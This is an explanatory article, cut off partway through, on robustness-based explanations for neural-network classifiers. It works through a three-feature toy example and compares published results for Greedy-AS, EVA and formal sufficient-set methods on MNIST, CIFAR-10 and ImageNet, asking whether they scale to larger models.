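# Do explanations based on adversarial robustness hold up beyond small benchmark datasets?

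## What is a robustness-based explanation, and what would it mean for one to hold up?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into "dog" or "cat", or loan applications into "approve" or "refuse". Many of today's classifiers are neural networks, and a person cannot tell from the millions of learned numbers in a network why it classified a particular photograph as a dog. Explanation methods are meant to give the reason in terms of features, which are the model's individual input variables, such as a pixel, a word or a column in a table. Some methods produce a feature attribution, which scores each feature's importance to one prediction. Others select a set of features and present it as the reason for the prediction.

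Calling a feature important implies that the prediction would, or could, have been different had the feature been different. Usually, "different" has meant "absent". A robustness-based explanation instead considers small changes chosen to disrupt the prediction as much as possible. It ranks or selects features by whether such changes to them can change the prediction, or by whether such changes to all the other features can.

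### The trouble with removing a feature

A network built for 784 pixels can't run on 783, so researchers can't test a pixel's importance by removing it. Instead, they replace it with a baseline value, such as black or zero, and measure how much the model's output changes. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* that a black baseline skews the result for a picture of a dark-coloured dog. Blacking out a pixel that is already black changes nothing, so the dog's own pixels get no credit, while bright pixels have an advantage unrelated to the dog.

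A feature's measured importance can depend on the baseline value that replaces it when it is removed. For example, a classifier might compute the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ + 0x₃ from three features and answer "yes" when the score is above 0 and "no" when it is below. The input (4, 0, 7) has a score of 12. With a baseline of 0, removing feature 1 lowers the score by 12, while removing feature 2 changes nothing because its value is already 0. Feature 2 therefore ties with feature 3, which never affects the score, even though feature 2 has the largest weight. With a baseline of 2, replacing feature 1 lowers the score by 6, and replacing feature 2 raises it by 8. Neither the classifier nor the input determines which baseline is right.

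Hsieh and colleagues proved more generally that when an attribution is (feature value − baseline value) multiplied by another term, a feature at its baseline value gets an attribution of exactly zero, however much the prediction depends on it. Integrated gradients, a popular method that adds up the model's gradient along the path from the baseline to the input, has this form.

The bias also affects the tests that researchers use to compare methods. In the insertion test, they start from a blank image, reveal the pixels in the order an explanation ranks them, and record how quickly the model's output recovers. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, Hsieh and colleagues found that integrated gradients scored 803 when the blank image was black, which was also the method's baseline, and 207 when it was white. The score for SHAP, which divides credit among the features by a rule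 from game theory, dropped from 657 to 90. Some of a method's apparent quality in such a comparison therefore comes from its baseline matching the test's, and both baselines are arbitrary choices.

One can soften this by averaging over many baselines, or by drawing plausible replacement values from a generative model, though that introduces the generative model's own biases. Bassan's *Formal XAI* lists three ways to treat the features outside an explanation: baseline masking, probabilistic masking, which samples their values from some distribution, and robust masking, in which an adversary chooses the values. The methods discussed here are based on robust masking.

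### Distance to a different decision

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to change the model's prediction. Image classifiers are known to be vulnerable to such changes, even when the altered picture looks the same to a person. Hsieh and colleagues measure this vulnerability for a set S of features. Their measure, Robustness-S, is the size of the smallest change that flips the prediction while altering only features in S.

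In the small classifier, the score has to fall by 12. Each unit of change in feature 1 is worth 3 points, so feature 1 alone must move by 4. Each unit of change in feature 2 is worth 4 points, so feature 2 alone must move by 3. If both may move and size is measured as Euclidean length, the most efficient change moves them in proportion to their weights (3, 4), which lowers the score by 5 points per unit of length. A change of length 2.4 is then enough (1.44 in feature 1 and 1.92 in feature 2). No change to feature 3 alone is enough.

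An explanation that names a set of relevant features can be tested in two ways. Flipping the prediction should take only a small perturbation when the relevant features are perturbed, and a large one when only the rest are. If the explanation may name just one feature, feature 2 does better on both tests. Flipping the prediction takes a perturbation of 3 through feature 2 and 4 through the others, whereas for feature 1 it takes 4 through that feature and 3 through the others. The baseline of 0 had given feature 2 no credit. Two methods search for sets or rankings of features that do well on similar tests. They are Greedy-AS, which Hsieh and colleagues based on these two numbers, and the later EVA, which combines verification with statistics.

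A robustness-based explanation doesn't need a baseline value, but someone still has to choose how to measure distance. If we record feature 2 in units one tenth the size, its weight becomes 0.4, the smallest change to it that flips the prediction becomes 30, and feature 1 moves to the top of the ranking. This matters less for pixels, which share one brightness scale, than for a table that mixes ages with incomes.

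Nobody can read a real network's smallest flip directly from its weights, but attacks can bound it from above and verifiers can bound it from below. An attack searches for an adversarial perturbation. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that most damages the prediction, and pulls it back whenever it leaves the permitted region. If the attack succeeds, the smallest flip is no larger than the one it found. If it fails, an adversarial perturbation may still exist, since a better search might have found one. A verifier tries to prove that no perturbation up to a given size changes the prediction. If an attack on feature 2 found a flip of size 3.5 and a verifier ruled out everything up to 2.8, the smallest flip would have to lie between those two values.

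Hsieh and colleagues used only attacks in their experiments, because the verifiers of the time were too slow and their bounds often much looser. Their distances are therefore upper estimates, and a feature may look unimportant merely because the attack on it was weak. Exact verification is NP-complete, and in practice the worst cases become intractable as networks grow. Many verifiers therefore compute an outer estimate of everything the network could output, which is easier to compute. If every output in that estimate gives the same prediction, the proof is sound. Otherwise, the prediction may be fragile, or the estimate may just be too loose.

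### Sufficient sets

Robustness-S is a distance, whereas the other main kind of robustness-based explanation is a set of features, found after fixing a distance in advance. This distance is the perturbation radius ε, the largest change allowed to any perturbed feature. A set of features is sufficient if, with those features held at their actual values, the prediction stays the same however the others vary within the radius. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) use this definition in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* and note that the set of all features is trivially sufficient. The sets of interest are therefore minimal sufficient sets, which stop being sufficient if any one feature is dropped.

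In the small classifier, an adversary who may move each free feature by ε can lower the score by 3ε through feature 1 and by 4ε through feature 2. The prediction stays the same as long as the total reduction is under 12.

| Radius ε | Largest fall, nothing fixed | Largest fall, feature 1 fixed | Largest fall, feature 2 fixed | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 4 | 3 | the empty set |
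| 2 | 14 | 8 | 6 | {1} and {2} |
| 5 | 35 | 20 | 15 | {1, 2} |

So the explanation depends on the radius. At ε = 1 no feature needs to be fixed, at ε = 2 fixing either feature is enough, and at ε = 5 both must be fixed. In *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) describe a three-feature classifier for which all three features must be fixed if unfixed features can take any value, but only one if the total change can't exceed 1. Older definitions of such explanations had no radius. According to *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), an overview of the field, with a radius the explanation no longer holds across all possible inputs, but researchers can compute it with existing tools for checking robustness.

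The row for ε = 2 also shows that one prediction can have several minimal sufficient sets with no features in common, a point that *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) makes for neural networks generally. These sets can also differ in size. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) give an example where features 2 and 3 together form a minimal set, although feature 1 alone is also sufficient. "Minimal" means only that no feature can be removed from the set without making it insufficient. The smallest sufficient set is called the minimum one, and it is harder to find.

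The minimal set found depends on the order of the search. The basic procedure starts with every feature fixed and frees them one at a time, fixing a feature again if freeing it would let the prediction change. Suppose the search starts with feature 1 at ε = 2. Freeing it risks 6 points, which is not enough to change the prediction, so it stays free. Freeing feature 2 as well would risk 14, which is enough, so feature 2 stays fixed. Feature 3 can be freed. The result is {2}, whereas starting with feature 2 would have given {1}. Testing each feature alone and freeing all those that pass does not work, because features 1 and 2 would both pass, but freeing them together could flip the decision. Boumazouza and colleagues state this as a general proposition about features that are irrelevant individually but critical together. If a verifier has proved that the final set is sufficient, the set is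 a formal explanation (many papers say "abductive explanation").

Huang and Marques-Silva also proved an exact link between sufficient sets and attacks. Suppose an attack set is a minimal set of features whose perturbation within the radius can flip the prediction. A set of features is then a minimal sufficient set exactly when it includes at least one feature from every attack set and removing any feature would break this. At ε = 2 the only attack set is {1, 2}, so fixing either feature is enough. At ε = 5 features 1 and 2 can each flip the prediction alone, so the attack sets are {1} and {2}, and both features must be fixed.

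### Robust explanations, a different subject

The term "robust explanations" is also used in a separate literature on whether the explanation itself remains stable. *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mishra, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) sorts that work by whether the input, the model, or the settings of the explanation method change. In its examples from finance, two loan applicants whose incomes differ slightly may get very different advice on how to win approval, and a dishonest firm could show an auditor an equally accurate model whose explanations hide its bias.

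In that literature, researchers perturb the input to test an explanation that some method has already produced, typically keeping the prediction the same. A robustness-based explanation is itself produced by perturbing the input, and the perturbations of interest are those that change the prediction. An explanation can describe robustness correctly without being stable, and vice versa. For example, raising feature 2 of the small classifier from 0 to 0.75 raises the score from 12 to 15. At ε = 2, the adversary can lower the score by only 14 points, which is no longer enough to change the prediction, so the minimal sufficient set shrinks from one feature to none. This small change to the input changes the explanation completely, though both explanations are correct. An attribution that simply reported the weights (3, 4, 0) would have stayed the same, but it would not have shown how close the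 decision was.

### Three ways to hold up

Whether these explanations "hold up" on larger models can mean three things.

In the simplest sense, robustness-based explanations hold up if someone can compute them. The one-at-a-time procedure runs a verifier for every feature, so the computation grows with the size of the input, and each run also takes longer as the network grows. Attacks take far less computation, but a search over sets of features still has to run many of them.

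The guarantee may also fail at a larger scale, where a method can keep producing sets that are no longer sufficient. Bassan and colleagues checked Anchors and SIS, two established methods that test sufficiency by sampling, on 100 images from each of three small datasets. At best, a quarter of the sets were sufficient within the radius. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the shares were 3% for Anchors and 0% for SIS. This is a harsh standard for methods that are meant to ensure only that the prediction will probably survive random changes, but the results show how little random sampling reveals about the worst case. A guarantee can also hold but be of little use, if the radius has to shrink until it covers almost nothing or the set has to grow until it includes most of the image.

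The remaining sense is that the explanation tells a person something true and useful, which a proof alone does not establish. At ε = 1 the small classifier's explanation is the empty set, which is provably correct and as small as possible but doesn't help anyone who wants to know why the answer was "yes". A harder problem is knowing which question the person was asking. On the input (4, 0, 7), all 12 points of the score come from feature 1 and none from feature 2, yet the distances rank feature 2 first because changing it is the quickest way to reverse the decision. Someone who wants to know what could most easily have reversed the approval should prefer the distance ranking, but a person asking what earned it has some reason to prefer the baseline's answer, despite its bias. The two questions are harder to separate for black pixels in a picture of a black dog, since the blackness is part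 of what makes it a picture of that dog.

### How small the benchmarks are

Most of the evidence comes from small inputs. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) names three image sets traditionally used to test the limits of logic-based methods: MNIST, with 784 input values per image and 10 classes; CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values and 10 classes; and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, with 3,072 values and 43 classes. The paper adds two medical tables, on heart-attack risk and obesity, with 13 and 15 columns. Bassan and colleagues used the same three image sets in 2025, as did Boumazouza and colleagues in 2026, though with CIFAR-10 only as an additional experiment. In 2020, Hsieh and colleagues, relying on attacks, had already tested a text classifier and a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection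 of web photographs that was long the standard test in computer vision. An ImageNet photograph at the usual 224 × 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image and 192 times as many as an MNIST digit. Language models can take far larger inputs, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a limit of 922,000 input tokens, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page lists a window of 1 million for Anthropic's model. The network turns each token into a list of numbers. At a modest 300 numbers per token, a full GPT-6 Astra prompt would come to about 277 million values.

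## Do explanations found by attacks and bounds keep their quality on ImageNet?

The distances in the three-feature classifier can be computed directly from its weights. For a photograph, researchers have to search for the pixels that make the decision easy to flip, and they have published ImageNet results for two methods. Greedy-AS runs thousands of attacks, while EVA computes a bound on what any attack could achieve or, on ImageNet, something that resembles such a bound. Both methods can rank features on ImageNet, but the published results conflict on how good the rankings are. Greedy-AS comes first on the insertion test in the paper that introduced it, and last on the same test in the paper that introduced EVA.

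### How Greedy-AS searches

Hsieh and colleagues evaluate explanations with Robustness-S, the size of the smallest flip through a set S of features. If an explanation presents the set Sᵣ as relevant, Robustness-Sᵣ should be small, and the complement score, the size of the smallest flip through all the other features, should be large. To score a whole ranking, they measure both for its top 5%, 10% and so on up to 45% of the features, and take the area under each curve.

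A set can do well on one test and badly on the other. If a photograph has two weak spots, and changing either one flips the decision, an explanation that names only one of them gets an excellent Robustness-Sᵣ. Its complement score is poor because the attack can still flip the decision by changing the other spot. Greedy-AS therefore has two versions, one for each score.

Finding the best set of a given size is intractable, so Greedy-AS scores each feature by how much it improves the distance, on average, when added to a random set of the others. This average is the Banzhaf value, which game theorists use to measure a voter's power in a committee. A simpler method is to repeatedly add the single feature that improves the distance most, but this fails when features matter only together. For example, if a 9 turns into a 7 only when two pixels both go dark, perturbing either pixel alone has no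 effect, so the simpler method has no basis for picking either.

Suppose we want a high complement score for the three-feature classifier, and the attack stops searching at a distance of 6. With no features fixed, the smallest change that flips the prediction has size 2.4. Fixing feature 1 raises this to 3, and fixing feature 2 raises it to 4. Fixing both leaves only feature 3, which can't flip the prediction, so the search reaches its limit of 6. Feature 1 adds 0.6 by itself and 2 when feature 2 is already fixed, an average of 1.3. Feature 2 adds 1.6 by itself and 3 when feature 1 is already fixed, an average of 2.3. Feature 3 adds nothing. Greedy-AS would pick feature 2 first. A linear regression that predicts the distance from which features are in the set has exactly these averages as its coefficients if it is fitted on every subset.

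An MNIST digit has 2⁷⁸⁴ subsets of pixels, so Hsieh and colleagues sample 5,000 of them in each round. For each sampled subset, they use binary search to find the smallest distance at which projected gradient descent succeeds, running 100 steps at each distance they try. They then fit the regression, move the best 5% of the features into the chosen set and repeat with the rest. Selecting the top 20% takes four rounds and 20,000 subsets.

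### A lead that narrows on one test

Hsieh and colleagues compared the methods on 100 examples from each of three datasets. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST, a ready-made ResNet (a standard network for classifying photographs) for ImageNet, and a text classifier for questions from Yahoo! Answers. Greedy-AS also led on both distances for the Yahoo! Answers questions. The table gives some of the image results. "Plain gradient" ranks pixels by how steeply the output changes with each one.

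| Ranking | Robustness-Sᵣ, MNIST (lower is better) | Robustness-Sᵣ, ImageNet | Complement score, MNIST (higher is better) | Complement score, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 82.81 | 43.97 | 98.01 | 31.62 |
| Plain gradient | 91.72 | 45.53 | 88.00 | 27.13 |
| Integrated gradients | 91.97 | 46.28 | 85.98 | 26.01 |
| SHAP | 101.49 | 60.02 | 75.48 | 18.25 |
| Random order | 193.75 | 56.11 | 64.44 | 17.98 |

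On Robustness-Sᵣ, Greedy-AS beats the plain gradient by 10% on MNIST and by 3% on ImageNet, where a t-test found no significant difference between the two. The last row of the table suggests that the gap shrinks because scores vary less on ImageNet, not because the search works less well on large images. A random order scores more than twice as badly as Greedy-AS on MNIST, but only 28% worse on ImageNet. In a large photograph, an attack works fairly well with almost any small set of pixels, so the methods' scores differ less. Relative to the gap between a random order and Greedy-AS, the gradient performs similarly on both datasets, covering 92% of that gap on MNIST and 87% on ImageNet.

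Greedy-AS does better on the complement score. Its lead over the gradient is 11% on MNIST and 17% on ImageNet, and its lead over each of the six methods is statistically significant in t-tests on both datasets. Greedy-AS therefore keeps its advantage at finding pixels that protect the decision when fixed. However, it has little advantage on ImageNet over a method that needs a single backward pass through the network when the task is to find pixels that flip the decision when perturbed.

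Hsieh and colleagues suggest that the gradient does so well partly because it doesn't use a baseline value. Another, simpler reason is that image classifiers are often close to linear over the very short distances needed to flip their predictions. In a linear classifier, the size of the smallest change to a set of features that flips the prediction equals the score divided by the length of those features' weight vector. The best set of any size is therefore the one with the largest weights, which is the order the gradient gives. When a network is close to linear, a computationally intensive search can improve little on that order.

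The search needs all its components to do even this well on ImageNet. Adding one feature at a time scores 58.45 on Robustness-Sᵣ, worse than a random order. A single regression without the repeated rounds scores 47.07, worse than the plain gradient, although on MNIST the single regression almost matches the full method (83.59 against 82.81). Hsieh and colleagues report that Greedy-AS takes 136 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 0.024 seconds for the gradient.

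Two other tests, Insertion and Deletion, depend on a baseline, in this case random values that fill in the missing pixels. On ImageNet, Greedy-AS had the best Insertion score, 183.66. Expected gradients, a variant of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, was second with 150.81. Deletion removes the top-ranked pixels first, so a good ranking makes the output drop quickly, and lower scores are better. SHAP had the best Deletion score, 143.27, compared with 219.52 for Greedy-AS.

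Hsieh and colleagues suspect that SHAP wins because of adversarial artefacts, meaning pixels that are easy to exploit but carry no meaning for a person. But in their own table, SHAP does worse than a random order on Robustness-Sᵣ, so the pixels it finds are not the ones a small attack exploits best. The suspicion also applies at least as strongly to Greedy-AS, which looks for exploitable pixels by design. A simpler defence of Greedy-AS is that SHAP's win depends on the filling. SHAP leads on Deletion when the blanked pixels are random or zero, but Greedy-AS leads for the other four values that Hsieh and colleagues tried. On Insertion, Greedy-AS is first for three of the six fillings and never lower than third.

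Hsieh and colleagues ran some of their checks on Greedy-AS only on MNIST. When they looked for small changes to a digit that would disturb its explanation, they could replace 61% of Greedy-AS's top features, against 45% for the plain gradient and 38% for integrated gradients. They attribute this to the network's sensitivity, and suggest explaining a more robust network or smoothing the explanation. They also showed that the method can explain why a digit is, for example, a 7 and not a 9 by counting only attacks that produce a 9, but all their examples of this are handwritten digits.

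### EVA replaces the attack with a bound

Greedy-AS relies on thousands of attacks, but a failed attack doesn't prove that no adversarial perturbation exists. *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2023) proposes using a verifier instead. Its method, EVA, uses a fixed radius and computes the adversarial overlap, the largest amount by which any other class's score can exceed the predicted class's score within that radius. If the overlap is negative, no perturbation within the radius can change the prediction. EVA then holds a group of features at their original values, computes the overlap again, and uses the drop as the group's importance.

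In the three-feature classifier at ε = 2, suppose "yes" has a score of 12 and "no" has a score of 0. An adversary who can change all three features can lower the "yes" score by 14, so the overlap is 2 and the decision can flip. With feature 1 fixed, the adversary can lower the score by only 8, so the overlap falls by 6 to −4. With feature 2 fixed, the overlap falls by 8 to −6. Feature 3 has an EVA score of 0. In a linear classifier, a feature's EVA score is always the radius multiplied by the size of its weight, so EVA again ranks the features in the same order as the gradient.

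The exact overlap is infeasible to compute for a real network, but a verifier can bound it from above. The bound is the highest score any other class could have within the radius minus the lowest score the predicted class could have. To save time, Fel and colleagues divide each image into a 12 × 12 grid and score the cells. This takes 145 bounds, one with nothing fixed and one for each cell. A computer can calculate them in parallel because none depends on the others, whereas Greedy-AS has to finish each round before starting the next.

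EVA's guarantee covers its bounds on the overlap, but not its ranking of cells by importance. A verifier can prove that the overlap is no larger than a certain number, and if that number is zero or less, the prediction is safe. But EVA's importance score is the difference between two of these upper bounds, which can be higher or lower than the true difference. Suppose the true overlaps are 2 and −4, as above, and the verifier returns bounds of 5 and 1. Both bounds are correct, but the importance score is 4 instead of 6. A less important cell could then score higher because its bounds are looser or tighter.

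Fel and colleagues prove that if exactly one closest adversarial perturbation exists and the radius equals its size, EVA ranks the features that this perturbation changes ahead of all others. Once the top features include all of these, they form the best possible set for Robustness-Sᵣ. But the proof uses the exact overlap, while the experiments use bounds and a preset radius. The closest perturbation to an image also usually changes nearly every pixel a little, and then the theorem guarantees the best set only once the set contains nearly the whole image.

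On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Fel and colleagues use a radius of 0.5, which lets each pixel change by up to that amount. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, the region that EVA covers includes a uniform mid-grey image. These changes are much larger than the small perturbations that motivated the approach. EVA's good results on the two small datasets therefore come from a setting closer to removing features than to changing them slightly.

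Fel and colleagues tested four kinds of bound on MNIST to see how much the quality of the bound matters. Interval bound propagation (IBP) carries the lowest and highest possible value of each neuron through the network layer by layer. The "forward" and "backward" methods instead track linear functions, starting from the input and from the output. The fourth kind, in the last column of the table, combines the other three. µFidelity is the correlation between the importance of a group of pixels and the fall in the output when a baseline value replaces them.

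| Measure | IBP | Forward | Backward | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overlap (lower means tighter) | 4.58 | 2.66 | 2.36 | 1.55 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | .148 | .150 | .115 | .089 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | .588 | .580 | .607 | .736 |
| µFidelity (higher is better) | .222 | .209 | .274 | .428 |
| Robustness-Sᵣ (lower is better) | .077 | .078 | .074 | .069 |

Fel and colleagues conclude that tighter bounds give better explanations, and conjecture that EVA will improve as verifiers do. The last two columns support that conclusion, but the first two don't, because the forward method is far tighter than IBP and does slightly worse on all four tests. The benefit presumably comes from a bound being equally tight for every cell, since an error common to both overlaps cancels when EVA subtracts them. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats the conjecture for the same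 MNIST experiment.

### The ImageNet version and its missing guarantee

Bounds loosen with each layer they pass through, and Fel and colleagues could not take the tighter methods through an ImageNet network. They used VGG-16, a convolutional network with 16 layers of weights, and split it before the last layer. For the first part, they added random perturbations within the radius to the image, ran each noisy copy up to the penultimate layer, and recorded the lowest and highest values of each of its 4,096 neurons. They then passed these ranges to a verifier, which bounded the output of the last layer. This "hybrid" method therefore verifies only one of the 16 layers.

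Fel and colleagues acknowledge that the hybrid "sacrifices theoretical guarantees". Random samples rarely include the worst case, so the recorded ranges are too narrow. The gap can be large, because random noise tends to average out across a big image while an adversary coordinates every pixel. The verifier errs in the opposite direction by allowing all 4,096 neurons to take their worst values at once, though there may be no actual image that produces that combination. The result is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the overlap, so a negative value proves nothing. On ImageNet, EVA is therefore a sampling method with a verifier's last step, and only its scores can justify using it.

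Fel and colleagues compared it with ten other methods, averaging each score over 500 images. The table shows the ImageNet results for six of the eleven methods. Grad-CAM++ draws a coarse heat map from the network's last convolutional layer, and RISE averages the effects of thousands of random masks.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | µFidelity (higher is better) | Robustness-Sᵣ (lower is better) | Seconds for 100 explanations |
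|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA (hybrid) | .070 | .289 | .048 | .758 | 6,454 |
| Greedy-AS | .088 | .047 | .023 | .612 | 180,056 |
| Plain gradient | .057 | .126 | .035 | .769 | 0.36 |
| Integrated gradients | .058 | .052 | .023 | .813 | 8.39 |
| Grad-CAM++ | .074 | .285 | .054 | .800 | 0.19 |
| RISE | .074 | .276 | .154 | .818 | 1,215 |

On ImageNet, Greedy-AS took 50 hours to explain 100 images, or half an hour each, while EVA took just over a minute per image. EVA was 28 times faster on ImageNet, compared with 260 times faster on MNIST and 364 times faster on CIFAR-10, so its advantage was smallest on the dataset where speed matters most.

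EVA's quality holds up less well than its speed. On MNIST it led on three of the four tests, often by a wide margin. On µFidelity, for example, it scored .428, while the next best method scored .378 and most scored below .14. On ImageNet it leads only on Insertion, by .004 over Grad-CAM++, which took about a fifth of a second for the whole batch. It is fifth on Deletion. Fel and colleagues rank it second on µFidelity, but in their table RISE is first and Grad-CAM++ second. On Robustness-Sᵣ, EVA is second, barely ahead of the plain gradient. Based on this table, someone who wanted a heat map for an ImageNet network and didn't care about robustness itself would have no reason to wait for EVA.

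A high Insertion score is also weak evidence that an explanation is useful. *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?* (Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called SHAPE to show this. SHAPE hides random parts of a photograph 6,000 times and scores each pixel by the average change in the output when that pixel is hidden. Most of the resulting maps are scattered blotches that a person can't interpret, yet on ImageNet photographs they beat Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on both Insertion and Deletion for three networks, including VGG-16. The maps may still be faithful if the network relies on scattered blotches, but the result means that EVA's narrow win can't replace a test with people.

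### First in one paper, last in the other

On ImageNet, Greedy-AS scored highest on Insertion for Hsieh and colleagues and lowest of eleven methods for Fel and colleagues. The larger images and different networks (a ResNet in one paper, VGG-16 in the other) may contribute, but scale can't be the whole cause because the same reversal happens on MNIST, where images have only 784 pixels. There, Hsieh and colleagues rank Greedy-AS first on both Insertion and Deletion when the filling is random, and Fel and colleagues rank it last on both.

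The baseline may also explain why the two papers disagree on ImageNet. Both fill missing pixels with random values between 0 and 1, but their images may use different pixel scales. Fel and colleagues use a radius of 5 on ImageNet, which makes no sense for pixels that run from 0 to 1, so their pixels presumably ran on a wider scale, such as 0 to 255. On that scale, the filling would be an almost uniform colour, whereas on a scale of 0 to 1 it is strong, multicoloured noise. On MNIST, though, the fillings probably did match, and the two papers still disagree.

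On both datasets, Fel and colleagues ran Greedy-AS with 1,000 sampled subsets per round and added 10% of the features at a time, whereas Hsieh and colleagues had used 5,000 subsets and added 5%. The smaller number of samples matters a great deal if Greedy-AS was ranking single pixels. On MNIST, the regression would then have to estimate 784 coefficients, and estimates from 1,000 samples have roughly twenty times the variance of estimates from 5,000. On ImageNet, it would have to rank 50,176 pixels, and 1,000 samples are far too few to determine their coefficients.

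Judging by their timings, Hsieh and colleagues probably avoided that problem by grouping pixels into blocks. One of their comparison methods blanks each feature in turn and runs the network once per feature, yet it took only 0.85 seconds per ImageNet image. If each pixel were a feature, that would be 59,000 passes a second, more than their graphics card could have managed for a ResNet.

Block size probably affects Insertion more than anything else. In the comparison by Fel and colleagues, the methods that mark whole regions (EVA, Grad-CAM and its successor, RISE, and a method that slides a patch over the image) all score between .232 and .289. Most of those that score single pixels fall between .050 and .126, and Greedy-AS is close to them at .047. A network can recognise a dog from far fewer pixels when they form intact patches on a blank background than when they are scattered. The two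 papers also give different impressions of Greedy-AS's maps. Hsieh and colleagues show compact regions on a Maltese's face, while Fel and colleagues describe the maps as noisier than EVA's.

Another difference is that Fel and colleagues ran only the version of Greedy-AS that minimises Robustness-Sᵣ, which looks for pixels that flip the decision. Hsieh and colleagues link Insertion to the complement score, because both reward sets that preserve the decision when everything else changes. Insertion therefore puts the version Fel and colleagues ran at a disadvantage. This doesn't explain the poor Deletion result on MNIST, however, since Deletion should suit that version.

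The scoring rules also differ. Fel and colleagues plot the probability of the predicted class as the whole image fills in. Hsieh and colleagues stop at 45% of the features, and they must have plotted the raw class score, because their Insertion areas on MNIST reach 803. A probability can't exceed 1, so 40% of 784 pixels would allow an area of at most 314. Choices like these can affect scores more than the differences between methods do. Chowdhury and colleagues report an Insertion score of .614 for Grad-CAM on a VGG-16 network, while Fel and colleagues report .232 for the same method on the same type of network.

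The conflict most likely comes from how each team ran and scored Greedy-AS. The main causes are probably the coarseness of the features and the number of samples. If so, neither the first-place nor the last-place ranking should count as a finding about the method on ImageNet. Rerunning both versions of Greedy-AS with the same blocks and a single scoring rule would settle most of the disagreement.

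### Scoring a method with its own attack

The one consistent result is that Greedy-AS has the best Robustness-Sᵣ on every dataset in both papers. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Greedy-AS chooses features to minimise Robustness-Sᵣ and so should be expected to score best. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge this and added Insertion and Deletion for that reason. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) make the same objection in *Rethinking Robustness* and say that the score "introduces bias" into comparisons between methods.

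Optimising a score is fine if the score measures the right thing. The more serious problem is that the search and the test use the same attack. Suppose projected gradient descent works badly on some region of a photograph, although a better attack could flip the decision there with a tiny change. Greedy-AS will rank that region low, the region will also appear hard to exploit in the test, and the mistake will count as a success. Fel and colleagues give this as the reason EVA comes second to Greedy-AS on MNIST. Their objection is reasonable, but a similar one applies to EVA. Their theorem is about Robustness-Sᵣ, so EVA is also doing well on a test it was built for, and the plain gradient probably benefits because the attack follows gradients.

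The remedy is to search with one attack and score with several others, keeping the smallest flip that any of them finds. On a network as small as the MNIST ones, a verifier can also supply a lower bound for each set. If an attack finds a flip through one set that is smaller than the verifier's lower bound for another, the first set certainly has the shorter true distance. Such bounds are out of reach on ImageNet for now, so only scoring with several attacks is possible there. If the gap between Greedy-AS (.612) and EVA (.758) held up under other attacks, it would be good evidence that the search finds the most exploitable pixels in large photographs. No choice of attack can settle whether those pixels make a good explanation. Hsieh and colleagues did compare the method's choices with people's, but in a user study on text.

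Kiourti and colleagues trained two networks for each of their datasets, one properly and one for only a pass or two through the training data, and found that Robustness-Sᵣ differed substantially between them for the same explanation methods. The score therefore reflects how easy the network is to fool as well as how good the explanation is. This doesn't affect comparisons of several methods on one network, which is how both earlier papers used the score. But we can't compare a ResNet's 43.97 with a VGG-16's .612, or treat a change in the score from MNIST to ImageNet as a change in the quality of the explanations.

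### Later attempts and vision transformers

Kiourti and colleagues also came closest to an independent trial of Greedy-AS at full image size, and it went badly. Neither the method nor its score finished "within hours" until they reduced the number of samples. They could then use it on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but not on chest X-rays of 224 × 224 pixels with a VGG-16 network, the same image size and type of network that Fel and colleagues had used. The three reported times per large image are thus about two minutes, half an hour, and too long to be usable. Differences in the number of samples and the size of the blocks could easily explain this spread, and anyone using the method will probably need to spend time choosing both.

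Faster methods that use attacks exist, but they have moved away from the original question. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) builds its attributions from attacks designed to carry over from one network to another. It covers 1,000 ImageNet images and five networks, including two transformers, MaxViT-T and ViT-B/16. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. The experiments show that attack-based attribution can run on transformers. But the paper scores the results by Insertion and Deletion, which don't measure whether the top-ranked pixels are the ones that most easily flip a transformer's decision.

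*Back to the Baseline* (2025) ranked attribution methods by their Deletion and Insertion scores, using nine baselines on a ResNet and a vision transformer, with 6,000 explanations for the transformer. On both networks, the Deletion ranking changed so much with the baseline that the paper calls it unreliable. The Insertion ranking was fairly stable on the ResNet but varied much more with the baseline on the transformer, perhaps because of the transformer's architecture or training.

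As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published Robustness-S scores for a vision transformer, or a rerun of the 2023 comparison on any ImageNet network. Nothing in the design of a transformer prevents either. Projected gradient descent needs only gradients, which are as easy to compute for a transformer as for a ResNet. EVA's hybrid needs a layer at which to record ranges, and ViT-B/16 has a suitable one near its end, much like VGG-16: a list of 768 numbers that feeds the last layer. At EVA's 2023 speed, 500 images would take about nine hours on a single graphics card from that period.

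## How large a network can a formally proved explanation cover?

Researchers scaled EVA to ImageNet by dropping its guarantee, but a formal explanation requires one, because a verifier has to prove that the set of features is sufficient. The largest network for which researchers appear to have computed such explanations has about 230,000 neurons and classifies images of at most 32 × 32 pixels. Each explanation took between one and two hours to compute, and the verifier timed out on more than a third of the pixels included in it.

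### One proof for each feature

The standard method is the deletion algorithm, the one-at-a-time search described earlier. It frees a feature only if a verifier proves that no perturbation of that feature and those already freed changes the prediction. One pass is enough because a feature that fails this test would also fail later, when more features can be perturbed.

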